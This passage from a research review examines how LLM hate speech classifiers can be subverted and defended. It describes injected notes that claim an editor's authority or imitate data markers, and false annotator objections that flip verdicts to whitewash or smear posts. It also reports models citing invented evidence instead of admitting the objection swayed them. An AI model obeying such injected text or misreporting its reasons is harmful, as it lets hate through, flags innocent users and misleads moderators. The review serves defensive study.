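A simple LLM check caught every injected passage in Sultana and colleagues' test without flagging any unaltered text. But the wording of such a check matters a great deal for hate speech. One check in the 2023 study prompted an LLM to judge whether a text was fit to send to an AI chatbot. It wrongly flagged 93% of the unaltered texts in the hate speech task, apparently because the LLM treated offensive content as an attack.

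The best evidence on current models comes from tasks other than hate speech detection. In *Confidence scores often separate but do not reliably block prompt-injection hijacks*, Yao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) asked models to sort news articles by topic and added a note saying that editors had already verified a different topic. In the larger of two tests, the note changed the answer to the attacker's choice in 65% of eligible cases with OpenAI's gpt-6-luna, 31% with Kimi-K3 and 30% with Qwen3.8-Flash. When the note also called that topic certain, it worked every time on all three models.

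The extra sentence also raised the models' confidence in the wrong answer, which makes it harder to catch injections by sending low-confidence verdicts to a person. When this safeguard was set to flag about 5% of ordinary articles, it missed 95% to 100% of the wrong answers that the more assertive note caused.

Yao and colleagues' most useful result for the single-stream explanation is that the developer's rules worked much better in the system message, the part of a request reserved for the developer, than after the question. They marked where each article began and ended, and told gpt-6-luna to treat everything in between as data. The assertive note still succeeded 33% of the time when these rules came after the question, but only 3% of the time when identical rules were in the system message. A version of the note that imitated the end marker succeeded 89% of the time when the rules came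 after the question and 4% when they were in the system message. The comparison covers only one model, but it suggests that a model can learn to treat its instructions differently from the text it is judging.

Models built only to choose among fixed options seem harder to redirect, but some attacks still work. *Decision Hijacking* (Wu and Lim, 2026) tested one such model, Jev, on 510 cases adapted from a test of AI agents. Injected text shifted Jev's probabilities but rarely changed its choice. Even attacks refined with feedback from its scores succeeded 3.5% of the time on fresh attempts. In Yao and colleagues' news test, the assertive note worked on version 1.14 of Jev 16% of the time, but a text found by automated search worked 78%.

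None of these studies tested the newer models on hate speech. A correct verdict on an open insult may be harder to override than one on a news article's topic, since many articles could plausibly belong to two topics. A verdict on implicit hate, where the evidence is weaker, may be no harder to override than one on a news topic.

### A false objection from a reviewer

Yao and colleagues' note invoked an editor's authority. A reviewer on a moderation team already has similar authority, and the platform wants the model to consider what the reviewer writes. Keeping instructions separate from posts therefore does not protect against a dishonest reviewer or someone who has taken over a reviewer's account.

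In *Whitewashing Hate, Smearing Harmless Content*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether an objection could change a model's verdict. They gave the model a definition of hate speech and a post, and asked it to answer "hateful" or "normal". They then gave it the same definition and post again, along with its earlier answer and an invented objection from "a trained human annotator", and asked for another one-word answer. Whitewashing means persuading a model to call hateful text normal, and smearing is the reverse.

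The objections came in four kinds:

- Bare disagreement says only that the annotator considered the post carefully and chose the opposite label.
- A shifted criterion adds a new rule. For whitewashing, only clear, direct and intentional attacks count as hate speech. For smearing, a text counts if it could reasonably reinforce prejudice.
- A false reason misinterprets the particular post. It might explain "Valdorians are all thieves" as a joke between friends, or find a hidden insult in praise of Valdorian cooking.
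- The last kind combines a shifted criterion with a false reason.

Linguists wrote the criteria. GPT-5.1 drafted the false reasons, and people checked that each one fitted the post and supported the wrong label.

The posts came from two collections. The Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC) has 44,671 social media posts involving stereotypes and bias. The Implicit Hate Corpus (IHC) has 19,133 texts and emphasizes hatred that depends on context. The table shows percentage accuracy on SBIC. Hateful and normal posts count equally, so a model that flagged everything would score 50%.

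| Model | Before | Bare disagreement | False reason | Shifted criterion | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 83.9 | 80.5 | 71.3 | 72.2 | 63.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 84.8 | 64.7 | 60.7 | 43.7 | 51.6 |
| Claude 4.5 | 85.6 | 41.8 | 49.1 | 38.3 | 37.6 |
| Gemma4-E4B | 78.3 | 74.2 | 47.0 | 67.3 | 45.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.9 | 52.2 | 29.5 | 38.6 | 22.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 73.0 | 24.2 | 6.1 | 11.7 | 4.2 |

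GPT-5.1 was the most resistant, but the combined objection still cut its accuracy from 83.9% to 63.4%. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell from 75.9% to 22.3%. For Gemini 2.5, the most effective objection was the shifted criterion alone, which cut accuracy from 84.8% to 43.7%. Adding a false reason made that objection less effective. Claude 4.5 also resisted a false reason better than bare disagreement. This may be because a bad argument sometimes gives a model something to reject.

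A model's accuracy before an objection is a poor predictor of how well it will withstand one. Claude started with the highest accuracy and lost more than half of it. In a comparison of three Qwen3.5 models, the largest was the most accurate before the combined objection (78.8%) and the least accurate after it (19.6%). The smallest fell from 64.8% to 42.6%, but it kept that much accuracy only because it called nearly everything hateful. It correctly classified 80% of the hateful posts and 5% of the normal ones after the objection.

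Not every reversal in this study is clearly a mistake, because a shifted criterion looks like a change of policy. The whitewashing rule conflicts with the definition in the prompt, which covers implicit hostility, but the prompt did not tell the models which should take priority. Some of the original labels are also doubtful. One IHC text labelled hateful only expresses hope that everything goes well at Berkeley that day. Neither point explains the results for bare disagreement. It offered no new rule or reinterpretation of the post, yet four of the six models still lost between a quarter and two-thirds of their accuracy.

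The prompt also required a one-word answer, so the results may not apply to classifiers that write out their reasoning first. All six models in the table have successors.

### Why smearing usually worked better

Most models changed correct "normal" verdicts more often than correct "hateful" ones. On SBIC, the combined objection lowered Gemma4-E4B's accuracy from 91% to 30% on normal posts, but only from 65% to 60% on hateful ones. On IHC, the four main models lost an average of 70% of their accuracy on normal texts and 23% on hateful ones after the same objection.

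Lu and colleagues suggest that hateful posts often contain clearer signals than normal posts. An insult is evidence against the claim that a post is a joke, but nothing in a normal post can rule out a hidden meaning. The criteria probably contributed too, because the smearing rule extends the prompt's definition while the whitewashing rule contradicts it. But they can't be the whole explanation, since smearing also worked better than whitewashing on most models when the objection gave no criterion. A general habit of flagging posts doesn't explain the difference either, because Gemma leaned towards "normal" on SBIC before any objection.

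Llama-3.1-8B was the main exception. Bare disagreement reduced its accuracy on hateful SBIC posts from 75% to 13%, and on normal posts from 71% to 36%. When the criterion was shifted, it caught fewer than 1% of the hateful posts in either collection.

Lu and colleagues describe these tendencies as stable for most models, but GPT-5.1's tendency varied by dataset. With the combined objection, it lost a larger share of its accuracy on hateful posts than on normal ones in SBIC, and the reverse was true in IHC. A platform would therefore need to test the effect of objections on both hateful and normal posts of its own.

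### Lost confidence and second objections

An objection can also weaken a verdict without reversing it. For three of the smaller models, Lu and colleagues measured

ΔP = P(correct label after the objection) − P(correct label before it).

They counted a verdict as drifted if the label stayed correct but this probability moved by more than 0.15. On a platform with a high threshold, a drift that large could let a hateful post through.

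For Qwen3-8B and Gemma on SBIC, whitewashing reversed an average of 20.5% of correct verdicts and caused another 5.2% to drift. Smearing reversed 57.0% and caused 4.8% to drift. Drift that left the verdict unchanged was therefore a small part of the total damage for these two models, but it was much larger for Llama. Bare disagreement reversed 49% of Llama's correct "normal" verdicts on SBIC, and about half of the remaining ones drifted.

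A second objection reduced accuracy further, by an average of 18.3% for GPT-5.1 and 30.2% for Qwen3-8B. The models received a shifted criterion followed by a false reason, or the reverse. Qwen3-8B's accuracy fell more when the criterion came first, while GPT-5.1's fell more when the reason came first.

Part of this came from the extra round itself. GPT-5.1's accuracy fell by a further 9% to 14% even when the second message only asked it to reconsider, without a new argument. The request may have acted as a hint that its answer was wrong. Asking a classifier to reconsider is therefore not a neutral check, and it did not reverse the effect of the first objection.

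The models' explanations do not reliably reveal that an objection changed the verdict. Lu and colleagues asked Qwen3-8B to explain its final verdicts. After the combined objection on SBIC, 60.5% of its explanations attributed the change to the annotator. After a shifted criterion on IHC, only 7.9% did, while 33.9% cited new evidence in the post for the annotator's label. A moderator who read one of the explanations citing new evidence would see a plausible interpretation of the post and little sign that an objection had prompted it.

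### Defences against false objections

Lu and colleagues tried two main defences that need no training. In the first, they added a comment from another annotator before the false objection. This comment used the same format as the objection but supported the correct label. In the second, they waited until the model had changed its verdict, then asked it to set the annotator's opinion aside and judge the text independently. The table shows the percentage of SBIC posts each model classified correctly when the false objection combined a criterion and a reason.

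| Condition | Qwen3-8B, hateful posts | Qwen3-8B, normal posts | Gemma4-E4B, hateful posts | Gemma4-E4B, normal posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the objection | 85.2 | 66.6 | 65.0 | 91.5 |
| After the objection | 38.1 | 6.4 | 64.2 | 30.4 |
| With an opposing comment | 99.8 | 7.6 | 98.7 | 24.2 |
| With a request for independence | 41.6 | 47.0 | 64.8 | 34.3 |

The opposing comment made the models flag almost everything as hateful, which is why it appears to restore the detection of hate completely. Qwen labelled 92% of the normal posts hateful, so its overall accuracy was only 53.7%. Disagreement between two annotators apparently led both models to choose "hateful". The defence is also hard to use in practice, because the researchers knew the correct label and could write a comment in its favour, whereas a platform could only defend the model's first answer, which might be wrong.

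Asking the model to judge independently helped mainly on normal posts, and mainly with Qwen. If Qwen had ignored the objection, it would have returned to its first verdicts, with an accuracy of about 76%. It reached 44%, so the objection still influenced many of its answers. A platform could avoid this by running the classifier again without the objection, but then the reviewer's comment would have no effect.

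Lu and colleagues trained three small models on examples of this kind of exchange, which worked much better. Before training, the combined objection cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy on SBIC from 76.0% to 22.3%. After training, it cut accuracy only from 87.6% to 84.6%. The other two models improved about as much, and the small remaining losses were mostly on normal posts. But they do not report whether the trained models still accepted honest corrections, and a model that had learned to ignore reviewers would have done just as well on this test.

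### Shouldn't a classifier accept corrections?

Reviewers are there to catch the model's mistakes, so a classifier that never gave way would make them pointless. Giving way can even be the rational response to bare disagreement. Suppose the model is right with probability a, the reviewer is right with probability r, and their errors are independent. If they disagree, the probability that the model is right is

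a(1 − r) ÷ [a(1 − r) + (1 − a)r].

Suppose a model is right 76% of the time, a reviewer is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the model has about a 26% chance of being right, so it should change its answer. On this view, much of the weakness comes from a system that presents an unverified claim as a trained annotator's judgment.

This defence of the models is only partial, because a useful classifier should respond differently to good and bad objections. An appendix to Lu and colleagues' study provides a test, in which they gave Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-E4B the same kinds of objection in support of the correct label. The combined version raised Qwen's accuracy on SBIC from 75.9% to 97.3%, and Gemma's from 78.3% to 95.2%. The table converts the accuracy figures into the approximate share of verdicts that each objection changed, out of those it could have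 changed.

| Model and objection | Correct verdicts lost to false objections | Wrong verdicts fixed by honest ones |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, bare disagreement | 31% | 51% |
| Qwen3-8B, criterion and reason | 71% | 89% |
| Gemma4-E4B, bare disagreement | 5% | 23% |
| Gemma4-E4B, criterion and reason | 42% | 78% |

Both models changed their verdicts more often when they had been wrong, even in response to bare disagreement, which contains no evidence about the post. They may have been less confident in those verdicts. But the difference is small for Qwen's responses to combined objections, where it matters most. If half of all combined objections were honest, only about 56% of those that changed Qwen's verdict would be honest, so the new verdicts would do little more than repeat what the reviewer wrote.

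Research on sycophancy, a model's tendency to give way to a user, found a similar pattern outside hate speech. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, asked eight models multiple-choice questions with definite answers, then challenged each model with a different answer that another model had given. In every condition, the models were more likely to abandon a wrong answer than a right one. But when a user asserted what the answer should be, with no argument, the models abandoned 93% of their wrong answers and 76% of their right ones.

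The models were also harder to sway, on average, when they compared answers side by side than when a user objected in conversation. When a user objected with full reasoning, the models abandoned an average of 45% of their right answers and 66% of their wrong ones. When they had to choose between the same two answers shown side by side, they abandoned 31% and 56%. They were also slightly better at telling good objections from bad ones in the comparison. GPT-4o mini, however, gave way more often in the comparison than in the conversation.

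These models are now old, and questions with definite answers are easier to settle than disputes about hate speech. A platform could still try something similar by giving the classifier an argument for each label, without saying which argument was its own or claiming that a trained annotator wrote the other. The nearest test of this on hate speech is Lu and colleagues' opposing comment, but their prompt still included the model's earlier verdict and two claims of authority, and the model responded to the disagreement by flagging nearly everything.

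## Which defences help, and what do they cost?

Restoring altered text to its original form and training on manipulated examples both help a classifier resist manipulation, but mainly the kinds its developers prepared it for. Defences usually also raise more false alarms, and because most posts are harmless, even a small increase in the false alarm rate can overwhelm reviewers. A platform can modify the text before classification, the classifier's training, its internal workings, or the decision afterwards.

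### Restoring the text before judgement

Adding a warning about disguised text to the prompt takes almost no effort, but it barely helped the models in SinoGlyphBench. Restoration instead turns altered text back into normal spelling before the classifier receives it.

Górski and colleagues did this for their Polish classifier with fixed rules that replace look-alike characters, close up spaced-out words, remove repeated letters and turn digits back into letters. Across six kinds of alteration, the classifier's average F1 score fell from 0.496 to 0.405, and restoration raised it to 0.473, recovering about three-quarters of the loss. When they combined several alterations, restoration recovered only about half. The rules need no training, but the team notes that they mostly reverse alterations it had applied itself. Someone who invents a new alteration might still evade the classifier.

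Fixed rules also fail when an altered word could have come from several originals. A model then has to predict the original word from context. This is one of the tasks in KOTOX, the Korean dataset from *Obfuscation Rules for Detecting and Detoxifying Korean Toxicity*. KOTOX contains 2,294 pairs of toxic and neutral sentences, each altered in three versions using 17 rules. Its three tasks are to decide whether an altered text is toxic, restore an altered neutral text, and rewrite an altered toxic text as a plain, neutral one.

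The researchers scored each restored text from 0 to 100 by how many short character sequences it shared with the original. Training on KOTOX raised a small Qwen model's score from 15 to 36. GPT-4.1 reached 53 with five examples in its prompt, while three native speakers averaged 82. On 144 real hotel and map reviews that reviewers had disguised, the trained Qwen model scored only 22, up from 11 without training.

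Restoration can introduce errors. Only 1% of the trained Qwen model's outputs still contained altered characters, but when the model failed to recover the original wording, it produced fluent but incorrect text. For example, it changed "spicy" to "delicious" and "seafood" to "beef". Such a mistake could erase an insult or create one, and a moderator who saw only the restored text would have no reason to suspect it. A platform could classify both versions and flag a post if either looks hateful, but a false alarm on either version would then flag the post.

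The most common failure in the rewriting task was restoring the spelling but leaving the toxicity in. A moderation platform would want that result, but the study tested restoration and classification separately, so it does not show how much restoring a text first would improve classification.

### Training on attacked examples

Adversarial training means adding attacked texts, with their correct labels, to a model's training data. It worked well on KOTOX. A RoBERTa detector trained on unaltered Korean sentences had an F1 score of 92 on unaltered text and 70 on altered text. Training it on the altered sentences instead kept the first score at 92 and raised the second to 85. A multilingual detector improved even more, from 54 to 90 on altered text, but the 54 is unreliable because its standard deviation across three training runs was 27 points.

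KOTOX alters neutral sentences as well as toxic ones, so a model can't do well by treating odd writing as a sign of toxicity. This may explain why the results look much better than those for GPT-4o-mini, which raised many more false alarms after training on CNTP, where only the toxic texts are altered. But the KOTOX test sentences use the same 17 rules as the training sentences, so the scores are little evidence of how well a model would handle new kinds of alteration.

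Kang and colleagues built a defence called CITD (Chinese Implicit Toxicity Defense) by training Qwen3-8B on equal numbers of toxic texts from their CITA attack and harmless posts from public datasets. For comparison, they trained another copy of Qwen3-8B on a mixture of the five public datasets. The table shows accuracy on test posts that were not used to train either model.

| Test set | Trained on public data | CITD | Difference |
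|---|---|---|---|
| COLD | 90.8% | 88.8% | −2.0 |
| SWSR | 90.6% | 91.3% | +0.7 |
| SCCD | 84.9% | 93.7% | +8.8 |
| CNTP (altered texts) | 98.5% | 94.5% | −4.0 |
| ToxiCN | 89.3% | 91.5% | +2.2 |
| Average | 90.8% | 92.0% | +1.1 |

The average gain depends entirely on SCCD, a cyberbullying dataset, and without it CITD would be slightly behind. The test posts were new to CITD but came from familiar sources, because Kang and colleagues had trained CITA on toxic posts from the same five datasets. They also didn't report how well CITD detects new CITA texts, which would be the most direct test of the defence.

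They also did not report false alarms. Each test set has 1,000 toxic posts and 500 harmless ones, and CITD made about 120 errors per set on average. If all of them were false alarms, it would have flagged 24% of the harmless posts. If none were, it would have missed 12% of the toxic ones. On a platform where most posts are harmless, the first case would produce many more errors than the second.

### Does training on one attack protect against another?

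Training a classifier on attack examples seems to help against similar attacks but not reliably against different ones. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) trained one BERT spam filter on a few kinds of attack, including inserted characters, and another on all of them. The filter with limited training was at most 2.3 percentage points behind on five related attacks, but 19.8 points behind on look-alike characters, probably because they change the character codes.

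*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found a similar limit in models that score texts, for example by their relevance to a search. Training them to withstand small changes to words did not reliably protect them against inserted content. Training on paraphrases gave weak and inconsistent protection and sometimes made a model easier to fool. If this also applies to hate speech classifiers, training on misspelled insults would do little to stop prompt injection.

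*destroR* (2025), a study of Bangla models, had more encouraging results. It reports that training on one attack also made other attacks less successful, and that training on all of them worked best. But the comparison included no model without adversarial training, so the study can't show how much protection carried over from one attack to others.

Ordinary training can make a classifier easier to attack without anyone noticing. In *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning* (2025), further training on hate speech data raised GPT-2's accuracy by 3.67% on average, but also raised the attack success rate by 20.4%. The models are old and small, but it still seems necessary for developers to test attacked texts separately, because better accuracy on ordinary posts does not imply better resistance to attacks.

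Training can also help a classifier withstand false objections from reviewers, but this doesn't teach it to read disguised posts.

### Switching off part of the model

In *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025) looked for the parts of a classifier that attacks exploit. Language models such as BERT process text in layers, and each layer has several attention heads. An attention head calculates how relevant the other tokens are to each token and combines information from them accordingly. In "Valdorians are thieves", for example, a head might connect "thieves" with "Valdorians". The tested versions of BERT and RoBERTa have 144 heads each, and Llama Guard 2 has 1,024.

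The researchers trained BERT and RoBERTa on two datasets: ToxiGen and Jigsaw, a collection of comments written by people. They then did the following:

1. Software with access to the model's internals replaced words until the verdict became wrong. It attacked harmless texts as well as toxic ones.
2. The researchers switched off one head at a time by setting its output to zero, and counted how many of the attacked texts the model now classified correctly.
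3. They switched off the heads whose removal helped most and measured the effect on ordinary text.

Accuracy on the attacked texts started near zero because the researchers kept only those that had fooled the model. Switching off a single head raised this accuracy by 70.4 percentage points for RoBERTa on Jigsaw and by 37.3 points, from 3.3% to 40.6%, for Llama Guard 2 on ToxiGen. According to the paper's summary, accuracy on ordinary text fell by no more than 0.6 points. That is correct for Jigsaw, but BERT lost 1 point on ToxiGen, and the researchers did not measure the loss for Llama Guard 2.

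In the RoBERTa result, switching off the head mostly corrected false alarms rather than stopping evasion. Only 7.9% of the Jigsaw test comments were toxic, so at least three-quarters of the attacked texts that fooled RoBERTa were harmless comments that it now flagged. The head helps the model detect toxicity, so switching it off makes the model flag fewer comments.

In a follow-up test, Furniturewala and Zubiaga switched off two heads in RoBERTa and varied the share of toxic comments in the test data.

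| Share of comments that were toxic | Accuracy gained on attacked comments | Accuracy lost on ordinary comments |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 87 points | 2 points |
| 50% | 49 points | 20 points |
| 90% | 10 points | 37 points |

Both columns change almost linearly, and extending the lines to 100% gives no gain on attacked toxic comments and a loss of about 41 points on ordinary toxic ones. Someone trying to get a hateful post past this classifier would still succeed, and the classifier would miss many more unaltered toxic posts. The results for RoBERTa on ToxiGen are more encouraging, because the gain grew from 27 to 38 points as the share of toxic texts rose.

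### Why training worked better on the other dataset

The researchers also trained each model on a mixture of ordinary and attacked texts. The table compares this with switching off two heads.

| Model and dataset | Accuracy on attacked text, heads off | Accuracy on attacked text, trained | Change on ordinary text, heads off | Change on ordinary text, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, Jigsaw | 66% | 66% | −0.2 | −6.1 |
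| RoBERTa, Jigsaw | 73% | 59% | −0.6 | −10.9 |
| BERT, ToxiGen | 29% | 45% | −1.0 | +0.5 |
| RoBERTa, ToxiGen | 30% | 59% | −0.7 | +0.2 |

Furniturewala and Zubiaga attribute the reversal to how each model does its task. Jigsaw's toxic comments often contain obvious words, and the models rely heavily on one head to detect them. ToxiGen's statements are subtler, and the models use many heads to classify them, so switching off one or two can't fix much, while training can adjust all of them together.

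For RoBERTa, the mix of texts probably matters too. About 45% of the attacked ToxiGen texts it misclassified were toxic, so flagging fewer texts as toxic could have corrected at most about 55% of the errors. On Jigsaw, flagging fewer texts could have corrected at least three-quarters of the errors.

Training substantially reduced RoBERTa's accuracy on ordinary Jigsaw comments, to 83.6%. At that accuracy, it must have wrongly flagged at least 9% of the harmless comments, even if it missed every toxic one.

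### Unequal protection of groups

Switching off heads helped much more with texts about some groups than with texts about others. On attacked Jigsaw comments, BERT's accuracy rose by 67 points overall but by only 50 points for comments that mentioned Black people. On ToxiGen, the gain was above 40 points for statements about Native Americans and as low as 10 for statements about Chinese people.

The researchers found that attacks exploit different heads for texts about different groups, so the two heads that matter most overall may matter little for a particular group, and an average across groups can hide this. But some of the differences between groups may not be real. The ToxiGen comparison used only about 50 attacked texts per group. On Jigsaw, switching off heads mainly corrected false alarms, so a group whose attacked comments were mostly harmless would appear better protected, even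 if the classifier still missed hateful posts about it as often as before. To know which groups are protected, a platform would have to measure missed detections and false alarms separately for each group.

### How a small rise in false alarms swamps reviewers

Suppose a platform receives 100,000 posts a day, 1% of them hateful, and people review every post the classifier flags. The classifier catches 80% of the hateful posts and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. The platform then adopts a defence that raises these rates to 90% and 3%.

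| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts flagged | 800 | 900 |
| Harmless posts flagged | 990 | 2,970 |
| Total to review | 1,790 | 3,870 |
| Share of flagged posts that are hateful | 45% | 23% |

The defence catches 100 more hateful posts but creates 1,980 more false alarms, about 20 for each extra hateful post caught. If reviewers can still check only 1,790 flagged posts a day and choose them at random, they will find about 416 hateful posts instead of 800, so fewer would be removed even though the detector catches more. Reviewing the highest-scoring posts first would help, but less so when an LLM gives nearly every flagged post a score close to 1.

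Real systems show the same effect. In *Bielik Guard*, Wróbel, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) tested two Polish safety classifiers on 3,000 real prompts to chatbots. Their false alarm rates differed by only about four percentage points (0.63% and 4.70%), but 78% of the first classifier's alerts were correct, compared with 32% of the second's. The percentages imply that both caught about 65 harmful prompts, while the first raised 19 false alarms and the second 141.

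### Stricter thresholds

A stricter threshold can reduce false alarms but make a classifier miss many more harmful prompts. Wróbel and colleagues corrected an overly sensitive threshold for crime in the second version of their smaller classifier. Its false alarm rate on the chatbot prompts fell from 1.20% to 0.63%, but the share of harmful prompts it caught in a separate set, nearly all about crime, fell from 70% to 56%.

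Tuning a threshold on the wrong texts can make a classifier flag harmless content. Górski and colleagues first tuned theirs on a collection with almost no harmless texts, so the tuning barely penalised false alarms. The resulting threshold for crime was 0.025, and the classifier flagged every safe text they gave it. A platform that tunes its threshold only on attacked hate speech could make the same mistake.

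### Agreement between several models

Using two classifiers can reduce either missed hate speech or false alarms, depending on how the platform combines their results. Suppose each catches 80% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, and their errors are independent. If the platform acts only when both flag a post, it catches 64% of hateful posts and wrongly flags 0.01% of harmless ones. If it acts when at least one flags a post, it catches 96% and wrongly flags about 2%.

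Real classifiers make many of the same mistakes, so the benefit is usually smaller. Górski and colleagues averaged the scores of two versions of their classifier. This slightly improved one result on their main test, but on four other test sets it never beat the better version, and on one it did worse. The two versions had the same design and training data, which probably gave them similar weaknesses.

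Chai, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content*, had more success by combining five different small models. An LLM first rewrites the incoming post several times without changing its meaning. Every model scores every version, and the system averages the scores, so a wording chosen to fool one model has less influence. The table shows how often the most successful of four attacks worked against this system and several alternatives.

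| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None (BERT) | 75% |
| Adversarial training | 63% |
| An LLM restores the text first | 35% |
| An LLM writes several versions, one model scores them | 32% |
| An LLM writes several versions, five models score them | 20% |

These figures are for rumours, though Chai and colleagues also tested the method on hate speech. Rewriting may be riskier for hate speech, because LLMs tend to soften hateful text when they paraphrase it. If most versions are milder than the original, averaging could let the post through. The method also requires an LLM to write several texts for every post, which would be expensive on a large platform.

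### Human review

People can read some disguised text much better than current models can, as native speakers showed when they restored KOTOX sentences. They can also correct false alarms if the queue is short enough for them to read each post properly. Sending them only the posts the classifier is unsure about would shorten the queue, but they would not see the confident mistakes that some prompt injections cause.

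Reviewing flagged posts also can't catch the posts that fool the classifier, because they never enter the queue. In the invented example, the original classifier leaves 98,210 posts unflagged, 200 of them hateful. Reviewers who checked unflagged posts at random would read about 490 for each hateful one they found. A small random sample is still worth reviewing to estimate how much gets through. To find most of the missed posts, though, the platform would have to rely on users' reports, which are least useful for coded language.
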